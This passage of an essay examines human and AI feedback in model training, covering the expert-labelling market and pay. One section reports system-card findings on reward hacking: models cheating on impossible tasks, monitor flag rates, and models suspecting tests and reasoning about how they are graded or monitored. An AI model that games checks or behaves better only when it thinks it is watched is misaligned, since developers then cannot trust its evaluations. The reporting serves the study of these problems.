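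凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on people who train AI models, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya. She lost her work to AI and then found a job through Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. Several hundred people on her project wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a rubric, which is a detailed list of criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. According to the feature, developers want automatic checks for work in other professions, like those programming already has. Workers also still do older kinds of rating. On her next project, Katya scored a chatbot's conversations with real users for tone and for how well it followed instructions.

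### Reward hacking in system cards

Developers disclose more about reward hacking than about the feedback that might cause it. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past work with Codex and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each redo the final turn. A language model simulated the tools, and a monitor flagged misbehaviour. Astra received low-severity flags on 13.62 per cent of tasks, compared with 19.46 per cent for Sol. Reward hacking was among the categories that declined. Serious flags fell from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra.

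Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, but on tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. During training, OpenAI saw a slight increase in reasoning about how answers would be graded or monitored, which varied by dataset.

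Anthropic gives its models tasks that have no legitimate solution, so a model can appear to succeed only by cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists these rates:

| Impossible task | Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | No warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming | Warned not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
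| Operating a computer | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Operating a computer | Warned not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every row. These rates do not measure how often either model cheats in ordinary use, where most tasks have an honest solution. They also do not identify the cause, which could be a faulty automatic test, a lenient AI judge or a hurried person.

People also have to decide what counts as cheating. *Claude Opus 4.5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic about a benchmark task where the model found an unexpected way to help a customer. The benchmark scored this as a failure. Anthropic called it creative problem solving, but said similar workarounds could count as reward hacking in other contexts. When the researchers stated the intent of the rules more explicitly, the model stopped using the loophole.

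### Years of AI feedback without a known disaster

Anthropic published its AI feedback method in 2022, and developers have used AI feedback in commercial training for years, in most cases without a publicly documented failure traced to it. The suspected signal in GPT-4o came from people, and the goblin reward did little harm, whatever kind of scorer it used. This is fair evidence that AI feedback does not quickly ruin a model when developers combine it with human labels, automatic tests and staff inspection.

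The public record is much weaker evidence that AI feedback could do without that human work. It has no control group, such as two versions of a deployed model that differ only in how much human feedback they received. Several things also change between one model and the next. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to improvements ranging from its pre-training data to its grading, so the drop in flags cannot be credited to feedback alone. The companies also choose what to investigate and publish. OpenAI retired the personality behind the goblins about four months after noticing them, and it could have kept the matter to itself.

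### The market for human experts

Spending on people has grown quickly despite the spread of AI feedback. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, was earning nearly $1 billion a year from AI training before costs, up from $550 million in January and at most $10 million a year earlier.

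Mercor's payments to its contractors grew similarly, from more than $1.5 million a day in February 2026 to more than $4 million a day by September. The February figure comes from Business Insider, as relayed by Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), and the September figure comes from Mercor's own website, as cited in Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Financial documents seen by The Information, and relayed by 茄子 in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), fit this trend. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, about 91 per cent of it from developers of foundation models, and pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which implies average payments of about $2.3 million a day over that period.

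The work is also moving to specialists. Doctors, lawyers and mathematicians write problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answers. Mercor says its average pay is $111 an hour, compared with $31 for an ordinary AI trainer. Recruiters have offered lawyers as much as $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

Nobody seems to know how big the whole market is. Inc. Russia reports that the research firm Gartner puts spending on AI data at less than $1 billion in 2025 and almost $6.5 billion in 2027. In TechCrunch's *Micro1, a Scale AI competitor, touts crossing $100M ARR*, the head of a company that sells such data estimated the market at $10–15 billion in late 2025 and expected it to reach nearly $100 billion within two years. The estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of ten or more, so they probably cover different things,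 and the larger one comes from someone who benefits from a large market.

### Why spending does not show need

Spending can rise without people working more hours. By Mercor's figures, a specialist costs 3.6 times as much per hour as an ordinary trainer. Vendors' revenue also includes data that people did not make. Micro1, the company behind the larger market estimate, sells automatically written descriptions of videos and can sell some datasets to several customers, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Inc. Russia.

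Developers may also buy more preference data than they need. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of it probably never contributes to a final model. A competing company has little reason to find out how few labels would be enough, because overspending is less harmful than risking a worse product.

Total human effort has probably not fallen, at least at the large vendors. At $111 an hour, $4 million a day buys about 36,000 hours of work. But human effort per graded answer may have fallen a lot. If a specialist spends four hours on a task and its rubric, the work costs $444. If an AI judge then uses the rubric to grade 1,000 answers during training, the human cost is 44 cents per answer, less than half of Lambert's minimum price for one human comparison. Developers do not publish how many answers they grade with each rubric, so outsiders cannot calculate the real figure.

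Better models can push the amount of human work back up. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for the vendor Surge AI, told Fast Company that he had constructed problems he was sure no model would solve for two years, but the latest ChatGPT solved them in half an hour. If developers want problems their models can't solve, each usable one takes more expert time as the models improve. The Pong overseer's work became more time-consuming in the same way.

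Developers are also building simulated workplaces where a model can practise whole tasks, and some researchers expect these to replace part of the human feedback. The simulations use real companies' messages and documents. According to Inc. Russia, Micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on such records within a year and pays between $100,000 and $2 million for a medium-sized company's records. The work of the employees who wrote them also contributes to training, but no count of labels includes it.
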